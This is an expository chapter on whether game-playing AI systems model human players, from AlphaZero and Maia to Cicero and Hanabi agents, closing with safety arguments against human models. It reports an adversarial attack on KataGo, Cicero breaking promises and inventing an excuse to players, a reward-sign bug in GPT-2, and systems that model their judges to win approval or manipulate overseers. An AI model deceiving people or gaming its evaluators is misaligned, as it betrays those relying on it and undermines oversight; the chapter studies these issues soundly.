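The network's design was the same for both kinds of data, so it doesn't explain the difference. In chess, Maia-3 uses the Chessformer design. When Monroe and colleagues trained that design on engine search instead of human moves, it added over 100 rating points to Leela, an engine already far stronger than any human.

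### Degrees of dependence on people

Some training methods fall between pure self-play and imitation. Considering the sources of the training positions and the targets separately helps show what each method could learn about people.

| Method | Positions | Targets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | self-play | search and results of self-play | AlphaZero |
| Seeded self-play | self-play from a network or positions that people supplied | search and results of self-play | AlphaGo Master |
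| Engine labels | human games | an engine's evaluations | searchless chess network |
| Imitation | human games | human moves | Maia |

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) describe the searchless chess network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. Producing the resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single computer process 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, the network evaluates each legal move once and picks the one it rates highest, without looking at later positions.

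The network in "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles and earned a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. Against other programs on the same site its rating was only 2299, so the higher rating may be partly due to the mistakes people make in fast games.

Stockfish's evaluation of a move is essentially the same whether a beginner or a master reached the position. Inferring a player's rating would therefore not improve the predictions of a network trained on Stockfish's evaluations, even though all of its positions come from human games. Inferring the rating does help Maia, which is trained to predict the players' own moves.

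People still influence the searchless network in two ways. The data contain more positions that people tend to reach, such as those where a player has just left a piece hanging, than positions that only engines would reach, so the network gets more practice with them. The labels also derive indirectly from human ideas about chess. Ruoss and colleagues note that Stockfish 16 evaluates positions with a network trained on the estimates of an earlier Stockfish, which used human chess heuristics. Any bias in those heuristics could persist in the labels, although Stockfish's search probably corrects much of it.

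AlphaGo Master, by contrast, began training by imitating human games, then continued with the same self-play algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. Self-play no longer rewarded the network for learning about human players, but it gave no direct incentive to erase what the network had already learned. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. This result doesn't isolate the effect of starting with human games, because AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed board features.

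### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had been given none of them. Many of the concepts, such as material, mobility and king safety, came from the hand-written evaluation function of an older version of Stockfish. The researchers fitted linear probes to the network's states at successive stages of training and found that many of the concepts became easier to read as training went on.

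The concepts that McGrath and colleagues probed for in AlphaZero are functions of the position on the board, and an engine that wins games needs many of them or something close to them. Finding them in the network therefore does not show that it learned about people. People also discovered that a queen is worth more than a rook, but this is a fact about chess and would be true if nobody had ever played the game. No amount of self-play would reveal that players rated 1100 often leave their queen undefended, because that is a fact about people.

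AlphaGo Zero played five corner sequences that are common among Go professionals before it came to prefer previously unknown variations. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered during self-play each of the twelve most common openings in a large database of human chess games. An opening's popularity depends partly on its quality and partly on the people who play it, and AlphaZero's games reflect only the influence of quality.

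The order in which AlphaGo Zero learned also suggests that it worked these things out independently. Human players learn about ladders, long zigzag capturing sequences, in their first lessons. AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training, after it had picked up subtler ideas. A network that had learned from human teaching would more likely have understood them early.

A probe can only find concepts that researchers already have labels for. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) instead searched AlphaZero's internal states for directions that corresponded to concepts largely missing from human games, and kept those that they could teach to another network. They then gave positions illustrating the concepts to four grandmasters, who tried to solve them before and after studying AlphaZero's choices. All four did better afterwards. This is modest evidence,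 since there were only four participants and practice effects cannot be ruled out, but it fits the distinction well. The grandmasters could use what AlphaZero had learned because it concerned chess, which they also knew.

A chess trap is a weak move that works only if the opponent answers wrongly, so its value depends on the opponent. AlphaZero can learn which traps work against itself, but its self-play games contain no evidence about which ones work against a club player.

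### The opponent inside the network

Any good chess move takes the opponent's reply into account, so a self-play network must represent the opponent in some way. The most detailed evidence comes from Leela. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Leela's policy network, run without tree search, had learned to look ahead.

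Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. Leela keeps a separate internal state for each square of the board. They ran the network on a slightly altered board, where a different move was best, and copied the state of a single square from that run into the run on the original board. In the tenth of fifteen layers, copying the square where White's second move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the odds of the right first move enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the most sensitive unrelated square would have reduced the same 50% to about 37%. A probe could also predict White's second move from the network's states, with 92% accuracy, before White had made the first.

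The squares of Black's reply had no comparable effect, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may have been too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Hiding Black's best answer also may not make White's first move look any worse, because White's plan works even better without it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to puzzles of up to seven moves, counting both sides. Probes found information about the opponent's replies there too, but copying states again showed no direct role for them. The replies therefore meet the probing requirement set earlier for an internal player representation, but not yet the intervention requirement.

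There is stronger causal evidence that Leela represents what the opponent could do. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke Leela's computation into many small features and changed them one at a time to see which ones affected its choice of move. Some features respond to squares where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate, and others to squares that the opponent's pieces defend. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but Leela gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues trace the checkmate's low probability to features that overrate the defence.

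These features represent the opponent's options. A model of a player would also predict which one that player is likely to choose. During self-play the same network guides both sides, and the result z that trains its value comes from a game between two copies of the program. If White would win a position with perfect play, but the program playing both sides wins 60% of the time as White and loses 40%, the network's value for that position settles near 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, although the correct value is 1. The difference is due to the program's own weaknesses. The network's move probabilities likewise predict what the program's own search would choose, for either colour.

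A self-play network learns a predictive model of its own play. It predicts strong replies because its opponents in training have always made them. Its training doesn't teach it to distinguish an opponent who will find the only defence from a tired amateur who will miss it.

It is still unclear how much of this is look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela gets right, where look-ahead is most likely to appear. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats their tests on "forgotten" puzzles and argues that learned habits override a look-ahead mechanism that still works on them. Cruz could not tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction matters little for the question of whom the network models, since the patterns would also have come from games against itself.

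### Opponents that self-play never produces

A program trained only against itself may be unprepared for other opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, which learns mainly by self-play. They trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games at settings where KataGo is superhuman.

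The attacking program plays Go so poorly that human amateurs can beat it. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the group. Strong human players have learned this strategy and used it, without help from a computer, to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs.

AlphaZero's search models the opponent as choosing moves the way AlphaZero would. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. This model of its specific opponent let the attacker, a weak player, beat the much stronger KataGo.

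Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) examined three defences: adding positions constructed by people to the self-play training, alternating between training new attackers and retraining the defender, and replacing the network with a transformer. Some of these stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

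I would be careful about drawing conclusions about human data from this failure. KataGo wrongly evaluated its ring as safe, and such rings are rare in human games too, so training on those games might not have prevented the error. The attack does show that a program can play itself millions of times and leave large parts of the game unexplored, because neither side has a reason to reach those positions. This causes occasional failures in two-player games with one winner, but it is a much larger problem in games where players need to cooperate.

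### Does "no human data" mean "no human information"?

In a post announcing AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the technique is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". This claim has held up well for playing strength, but it needs checking for the information the network contains, because people made several choices that shaped the result.

People designed chess, and its rules lasted because generations of players enjoyed them. Someone who knew a lot about people could therefore infer a little from the rules about human attention spans. A network trained without any data about people has nothing to connect the rules to. It learns how a bishop moves, but its predictions don't depend on why people settled on that rule.

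The AlphaGo Zero team also list the knowledge of Go that they built in. The program had the rules and a scoring system, an input shaped like the board, and the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. The network's design came from image recognition. All of this makes learning easier, but it includes nothing about how people play. AlphaZero dropped the assumption about rotations, which is false for chess, and used nearly the same settings for all three games.

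The least obvious way for a network to gain information about human players is through the choice of which version to keep. AlphaGo Zero tested a new version of its network after every 1,000 training steps and adopted it only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best. This step was automatic, and AlphaZero omitted it. People decided the network's size and when to stop training, and the AlphaGo Zero team tuned the search settings to improve results in self-play. All the tests that the team describes as part of training measured strength against other versions of the program. If the team had kept the version that best matched professional moves, that choice would have given the network information about human play, even without training on human games.

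Picking one network out of 1,000 conveys at most about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1000). Maia-2's perplexity was about 4, so a single human move carries about 2 bits (log₂ 4) for a good predictor. The selection can therefore convey no more information than about five moves, whereas Maia learned from millions of games. That is enough to pick the most humanlike of the 1,000 networks, but not to give it detailed knowledge of how beginners go wrong if none of the networks already had it.

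## Games where good play depends on predicting people

AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without any data about people. This was possible because chess is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player can do well against any opponent without knowing anything about them. That is not true of games in which players need allies or partners. Programs that play those games well with people usually contain a model of human play that their designers deliberately included.

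### What the zero-sum guarantee covers

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a finite two-player zero-sum game always has a strategy of this kind. If u(π, σ) is the average result of strategy π against strategy σ, the value it guarantees is

v = max_π min_σ u(π, σ)

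The minimum is π's average result against the opponent's most damaging strategy, and the maximum is the best such result over all π. In a balanced game, such as chess with colours drawn by lot, v is zero, so a player using the best π never loses on average. Suitable self-play algorithms approach such a strategy given enough computing power. KataGo's losses to a much weaker attacker show that a real program can be far from it.

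In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random one-third of the time guarantees that a player will at least break even on average. Against someone who always plays rock, this strategy still only breaks even, while paper wins every round. So in a two-player zero-sum game, a player doesn't need a model of the opponent to secure the guaranteed result, but a model can help them do better.

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Either habit is an equilibrium, meaning that neither driver gains by switching alone, but a driver who follows one habit among people who follow the other will crash. This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where a strategy from one equilibrium does equally well against a strategy from another. A driver can't work out which habit is right just from the situation, and has to know what other people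 do.

The guarantee is also weaker in games with more than two players. Diplomacy is zero-sum too, since its seven players' scores add up to a fixed total. But six players can gang up on the seventh and leave that player with almost nothing, so the worst case is close to zero for every strategy. A player's result depends mostly on who cooperates with whom.

### A Diplomacy agent trained from scratch

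Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A player wins by holding 18 supply centres. Each turn, all players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support the move of another unit, including another player's, and attacks often fail without support. Players negotiate privately before each turn, except in the no-press version, where they can communicate only through their moves.

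If nobody wins, each player's score is their squared centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The average score among seven players is 1/7, or 14.3%.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, by self-play, without human games. DORA resembles AlphaZero, but because all players move at once, it replaces tree search with a calculation for the current turn. It collects promising orders for every player, scores the resulting positions with its value network, and looks for an approximate equilibrium among those orders.

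In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA won 87% of 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues tested programs by having one copy of a program play with six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, learned from human games and searches one turn ahead. The "human start" agent began with networks trained on human games and continued training through self-play.

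| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below average among players that had learned from human games, but those players did far worse among copies of DORA. The third row is the most informative because the two DORA runs used the same method and rules, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain why either scored so badly among copies of the other. More likely, each run had developed its own habits of cooperation. An attack and its support must match exactly, so an agent that supports one attack gains nothing if its ally makes a different one, even if both plans are equally good.

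The "human-like players" in these tests were programs. DORA later played 50 games with real people in the tournament described below and scored 13%. The six people in each game averaged (100 − 13)/6 = 14.5%, so DORA did slightly worse than they did. That is a mediocre result, but the same method had beaten top players in the two-player version.

### Planning that stays close to human play

Starting from human games helped, but further self-play can move an agent away from human habits. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, which counters this drift by penalizing the planner whenever it departs from an anchor policy τ, a network trained to imitate people.

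Consider one player choosing among moves with known values Q(a). piKL looks for the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a))

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from the anchor, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they separate. The number λ is the price of departing from human play. At the best mixture, moving a little probability from one move to another can't help, so the derivative with respect to π(a) must equal the same constant c for every move:

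Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ = c

Solving for π(a), and absorbing everything that is the same for all moves into the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to one, gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people play one move 90% of the time and another 10%, but the popular move has a value of 0 and the rare one a value of 1. At λ = 1 the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, so the better move gets a probability of about 23%. At λ = 0.2 its weight is 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.8, and its probability rises to about 94%. The two moves are equally likely at λ ≈ 0.46. A move with zero probability under the anchor stays at zero at any λ.

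In Diplomacy, the value of an order depends on what the other players do. piKL therefore starts with a guess at how likely each player is to choose each order. It calculates each order's value against that guess, applies the formula to each player, averages the result into the guess and repeats.

The anchor also determines which of several equally good plans is chosen. Suppose two allies can attack through Belgium or Holland, and an attack is worth 1 if both choose the same route and 0 otherwise. If people choose Belgium 90% of the time, Belgium is worth 0.9 with a typical human ally and Holland 0.1. At λ = 0.2, the formula makes Belgium 9 × e⁴, or about 490, times as likely as Holland. Self-play from scratch could just as well have settled on Holland.

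### Better predictions in chess and Go

AlphaZero's search formula contains something like an anchor. The term k × P(a) draws the search towards moves to which the network assigns a high probability, P(a). Jacob and colleagues cite a proof that such a search approximately maximises value minus a penalty for departing from P. If P comes from a network trained on human games, a large k keeps the search close to human play.

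Jacob and colleagues tested this with three Maia networks and a Go network they trained on about 73,000 professional games. They searched 50 continuations, and the table shows results for the best of five settings of k.

| Players predicted | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
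| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

In the earlier work, search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 points, but that search used a standard engine's settings. Jacob and colleagues also saw accuracy fall with their smallest k, to 47.4% for players rated 1100. The gain for those players is so small that choosing the best of five settings could explain much of it. The gain for players rated 1900 is harder to explain that way. A larger gain for stronger players also makes sense, because they calculate more and search imitates some of that calculation.

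Many settings also made the networks much stronger. Some versions with search won over 90% of their games against the network alone and still predicted people better. Jacob and colleagues did not test them in games against people. Monroe and colleagues later described the gain in prediction as slight, and Maia-3 has since improved on the original Maia's predictions by much more without any search.

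In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human orders no better than plain imitation, but with λ = 0.1 it was about as accurate and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation network. With λ = 0.001, which pulls the search only mildly towards human play, it scored about 5% more than a search without that pull and predicted orders about 6% more accurately. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

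### The 2022 tournament

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used piKL during self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. It also replaced the single λ with a range, because people differ in how closely they follow habit. If half the players in the earlier example had λ = 1 and half had λ = 0.2, the better move would have an average probability of about 59%. Diplodocus predicts the other players with a mixture of λ values like this one, but it usually chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, so human habits have very little influence on them.

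Before involving people, Bakhtin and colleagues tested several agents with the same network design among a varied group of programs. The results show a clear effect of human data. DORA, trained without human data, scored 13%. A version that started from human imitation scored 15%, and one that also kept drawing its candidate orders from the human network during training scored 20%. Two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different ranges of λ, scored 28% and 29%.

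Then 62 people, from beginners to experts, played 200 games, each with six people and one program. They knew a program was playing but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour instead of by results, to discourage collusion. The table ranks participants who played at least five games by a version of the Elo rating.

| Participant | Games | Average score | Rank of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
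| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 32 |

The tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, because the margins of error are about 4 points for the Diplodocus agents and 6 for the highest-ranked person. It also doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, which Bakhtin and colleagues trained purely to beat imitators of human players. A contractor mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early. But both Diplodocus agents scored about twice as much as DORA, a difference far larger than the margins of error.

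Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and each also named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

### Cicero

Full Diplomacy adds conversation, and an agent trained by self-play alone would have no reason to converse in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which combines piKL with a language model. The work used records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included messages, with 12.9 million messages in total.

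The main difficulty was connecting Cicero's messages to its planned moves. Bakhtin and colleagues defined the intent of a message as the orders that sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation stopped there. They trained an intent model to predict these orders, using only situations where another model had classified the players as truthful about their plans. They then used the intent model to label every message in the archive, and trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to write each message from the board, the conversation and the intent. During a game, Cicero's planner supplies the intent. For example, if the plan is to move into Bulgaria with Austria's help, Cicero might send Austria a request for support.

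The planner uses an anchor policy that depends on the conversation as well as the board. In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposes ending a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and pulls back its own fleet. If England answers angrily, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its defences in place. If England agrees but demands that Cicero give up two key positions, the planner rejects that demand because the value network shows that Cicero would be too exposed. Cicero predicts betrayal when breaking the agreement would benefit the other player enough, and has no separate lie detector for messages.

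Finally, Cicero filters its messages. One filter, a group of 16 classifiers, detects nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another removes messages that fit the intent badly, and caught 65% of the mismatches experts had marked. A third estimates how each message would change the other players' behaviour and blocks those that would hurt Cicero, for instance by revealing an attack to its target.

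Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods, under accounts that did not reveal it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game and won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game transcripts and disagreed. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. By this definition, a program can deceive without having beliefs or intentions.

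In one game of Diplomacy, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game, Cicero agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. On another occasion, after a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero explained its absence by saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

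In a Reddit question-and-answer session, the Cicero team, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that the agent may change its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie". Much of the dispute depends on whether abandoning a promise counts as deception, and Cicero's design makes abandoned promises likely. Cicero makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and only the anchor favours consistency with earlier messages in the final choice of orders. For later turns, the intent comes from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year is closer to a forecast of what people usually do than to a commitment. The planner also does not account for the long-term damage a broken promise does to a relationship.

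The North Sea case is harder to explain as a change of mind, because the agreement with Germany came first. The message about the girlfriend isn't about orders, so the intent doesn't determine whether it is true. These examples show that Cicero sometimes misled people, but not how often, because Park and colleagues selected them.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure deception by running two dozen games between Cicero and people. They asked the players to mark messages they considered lies, and used a language parser to extract promised orders from messages. They counted a broken commitment whenever a promised order was missing from the sender's final orders, even if the sender had honestly changed plans. They found Cicero less deceptive and less persuasive than the people, although it won nearly every game. This is compatible with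 Park and colleagues' examples, because a program can sometimes mislead people and still do so less often than human players.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play each other, with three of the seven able to send messages. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, with an uncertainty range that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. They conclude that Cicero wins through strategy rather than talk. The test may understate the value of talking with people, because the copies already play alike and have less to communicate. Either way, Cicero's success is weaker evidence than it first appears that the program can influence people through conversation, which is relevant to concerns about manipulation.

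Newer work uses general language models instead of a specialised system. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), for example, describes a harness for testing any such model on the full game. These models also depend on human data, since they learned from large amounts of human text.

### Hanabi and private conventions

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player sees the others' cards but not their own. The team tries to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Experienced players use conventions to give hints extra meaning. For example, a hint about a newly drawn card may mean "play this card now".

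Agents that learn Hanabi by self-play invent conventions. For example, a hint about blue cards could come to mean "discard your oldest card". The agent can score very well with a copy of itself, but a human partner would think the hint was about blue cards. Bakhtin and colleagues note in their tournament paper that agents trained this way play poorly with people in both Hanabi and no-press Diplomacy.

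Other-play, a training method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, is designed to prevent private conventions without using human data. During training, it changes arbitrary labels, such as the names of the colours, for one partner without changing the rules. A convention that depends on the label "blue" then fails, because the partner may call that colour red.

Suppose two strangers each choose one of six boxes without talking. Five boxes are identical and one is painted. The strangers win 10 points if they choose the same identical box, 8 if they both choose the painted box, and nothing otherwise. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the identical boxes and always wins 10 with itself. Another agent trained the same way may have settled on any of the five, so together they win 10 × 1/5 = 2 points on average. Agents trained with other-play can't favour one identical box over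 another, so they both choose the painted box and win 8.

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them by a fixed simple policy, such as acting at random, while still expecting sensible play from then on. A random partner's hint carries no hidden message, so the agent learns only the hint's literal content. If a hint identifies a card as a 1 and no stacks have been started, the card is safe to play whatever conventions the partner uses. Researchers can then repeat the training with the resulting agent as the assumed partner, which adds conventions in a predictable order.

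Both methods replace data about people with an assumption about what strangers can work out for themselves. The assumption should help most with conventions that follow from the game's structure. It can't supply a custom that people follow only because others do, such as driving on the left. Bakhtin and colleagues report in their tournament paper that such methods had some success in simplified settings, but that nobody had shown them to be competitive with people in large cooperative games.

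### Hanabi agents tested with people

Jacob and colleagues also applied their anchored search to Hanabi, where it predicted human moves at least as well as imitation did and scored much higher. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested agents with human partners. One agent, BR-BC, learned to respond as well as possible to a network that imitates people. Another, piKL3, also used search and training that stay close to human play. For comparison, experts with more than 500 hours of experience played with the same mix of partners. Everyone had a random username, and the agents waited longer before moves they were less certain about so that their speed wouldn't reveal them.

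Both agents scored better overall than the experts. The agents generally did better with less experienced partners, while the experts did better with other experts. The groups were small and the margins of error large, so the difference between types of partner is only a trend. Experts mostly play with people they know and discuss their strategies after games, so a test with strangers may have put them at a disadvantage that has little to do with skill.

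Tests with people are expensive and difficult to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained programs on a large set of human Hanabi games to stand in for human partners. They run these programs on a server where other researchers can test their agents in games for two or three players. They released only 3,079 games for training, to encourage methods that need little human data, and kept the programs private so that nobody can train an agent specifically to suit them.

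An agent that does well in this challenge has learned to cooperate with a model of people, which may lack habits that real people have. The Diplomacy tests give some reason for optimism about such substitutes, because games among programs ranked the agents in roughly the same order as games among people, though some scores differed. BRBot scored 18% among programs and 23% among people, while DORA scored 13% in both settings and the Diplodocus agents scored between 26% and 29%. Hanabi depends more heavily on conventions, so a model of people could be a less accurate substitute there.

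### A model of people inside the objective

In this chapter's games, the value of a move depends on what the other players will do. Written out for a player facing people whose joint moves are b, it is

Q(a) = Σ_b p(b) u(a, b)

where p(b) is the probability that people choose b and u(a, b) is the value of the result. Without p(b), the agent can't compute the quantity it is trying to maximise. Maia also predicts people, but prediction is its whole task. Karvonen's network had no instruction to estimate skill, and researchers had to search its internal states to find out whether it did. In Diplodocus and Cicero, the human model is a component that the designers trained, named and connected to the planner.

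The anchor is a predictive player model, and piKL adds the assumption that players pursue their own interests. Cicero also accounts for what each player knows. If it has arranged a secret attack with Germany, it predicts England's orders without assuming that England knows about the plan. This is closer to player simulation than anything in the chess networks, because the program works out what a person would choose from that person's information and goals. The simulation is still crude, since Cicero considers a limited set of likely orders for the current turn and leaves out trust, resentment and long-term plans.

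Replacing piKL's anchor with one that gives every legal order the same probability would remove the human data without changing the algorithm. Jacob and colleagues point out that the method would then predict players who make mistakes at random, with large mistakes less likely than small ones. Such players have no preference for the Belgian route over the Dutch one, so an agent relying on this model could not tell which attack a human ally was about to support.

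## The safety case for avoiding models of humans

The designers of Cicero and Diplodocus built a model of people into their programs because the games required it. Some AI safety researchers think the builders of much more capable systems should leave such models out where they can. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Its definition of a human model covers anything a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, behaviour or approval, and any imitation of other parts of human thought or behaviour.

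They want more practical research on systems without human models, alongside the research on systems that have them, and they don't consider their arguments decisive. But they think a developer should decide early whether to model humans, because it is worth doing only if it is done very well.

### Judging a system that knows its judges

Suppose an AGI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers aren't sure it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from invented cities. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision to go ahead should depend partly on whether the system models humans. The developers can see only whether a design looks good to them. A system that knows about transport but not about people can make a bad design look good only by accident. One that also knows what people approve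 of may have found designs that appeal to the developers but would serve the city badly.

Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and every good design looks good. If 10% of the bad ones also look good, an approved design is good with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91%. If the system's knowledge of its judges raises that 10% to 80%, the probability falls to 56%, barely above the 50% chance before inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the material.

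"Thoughts on Human Models" (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, describes the problem in terms of mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The more information a system's outputs share with the judges' verdicts, the less independent the audit is. This is only approximate, since good designs and competent verdicts ought to agree. The concern is information about the judges that the quality of the design doesn't explain. In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Garrabrant said that he hadn't meant mutual information as the actual measure, and that the right concept may not exist yet.

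Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. Developers who reject odd designs, debug the system and try again will gradually favour versions whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be much weaker than the pressure during training. The earlier arithmetic about AlphaGo Zero supports that expectation, because choosing among finished versions conveys very little information.

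The best objection is that knowledge of people also makes the designs better. A planner who doesn't know when people travel or how far they will walk to a station will plan badly, and Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even specifying this task without modelling humans is hard. If only 5% of the ignorant system's designs are good, an approved one is good with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or 34%, which is worse than the 56% for the system that knows its judges. The objection is weaker for tasks such as proving theorems, where knowledge of people adds little. But a program can check a formal proof, so human approval matters less there.

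### Bugs in a system that knows what people want

A sound design can still fail through an ordinary programming mistake. Kumar and Garrabrant expect such mistakes to do more harm when the system contains a lot of information about human preferences, because its behaviour depends on that information. In their toy example, a reversed sign makes a puzzle solver avoid solving puzzles, but it makes a system meant to satisfy people seek whatever they want least.

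OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training its language model GPT-2 on people's ratings of its text. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty for straying from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. OpenAI had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Without the ratings, the model could still have failed in many ways, but it would have had no information about which text people liked least.

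Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that if a system cares about the same things as people, an opponent can put pressure on it by threatening those things.

One reader of the post replied that any agent with goals can be threatened, whether or not it has a bug, and that an indifferent system may be no safer. If a capable system had some unrelated goal, nothing in that goal would stop it from threatening people, while a system whose values were a slightly wrong version of human ones might still have enough of them right to refrain. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that the very worst outcomes become more likely when a system has learned about people. Whether that outweighs the danger from indifference depends on how often each kind of failure would occur, and nobody in the exchange could estimate this.

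### Manipulation

Someone who knows what mistakes people make can more easily break into a secure system, hide their activity and mislead an overseer. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a system with accurate models of people needs only a small change to start manipulating them.

Another reader found this too sweeping. A police department might train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes its detectives will solve. That is a model of human behaviour, but it doesn't bring anyone closer to committing a crime that detectives can't solve.

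By 2021 Garrabrant had a different account of closeness, based on what an overseer can tell from a system's internal states, and he considered it the strongest reason for avoiding human models. He thought twenty years of serious effort might produce tools that distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that thinks about people for legitimate reasons from one that is trying to manipulate them. On this account, it makes sense to ban all thinking about people, including harmless cases like the police model, because that is the only ban overseers could enforce. Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about it.

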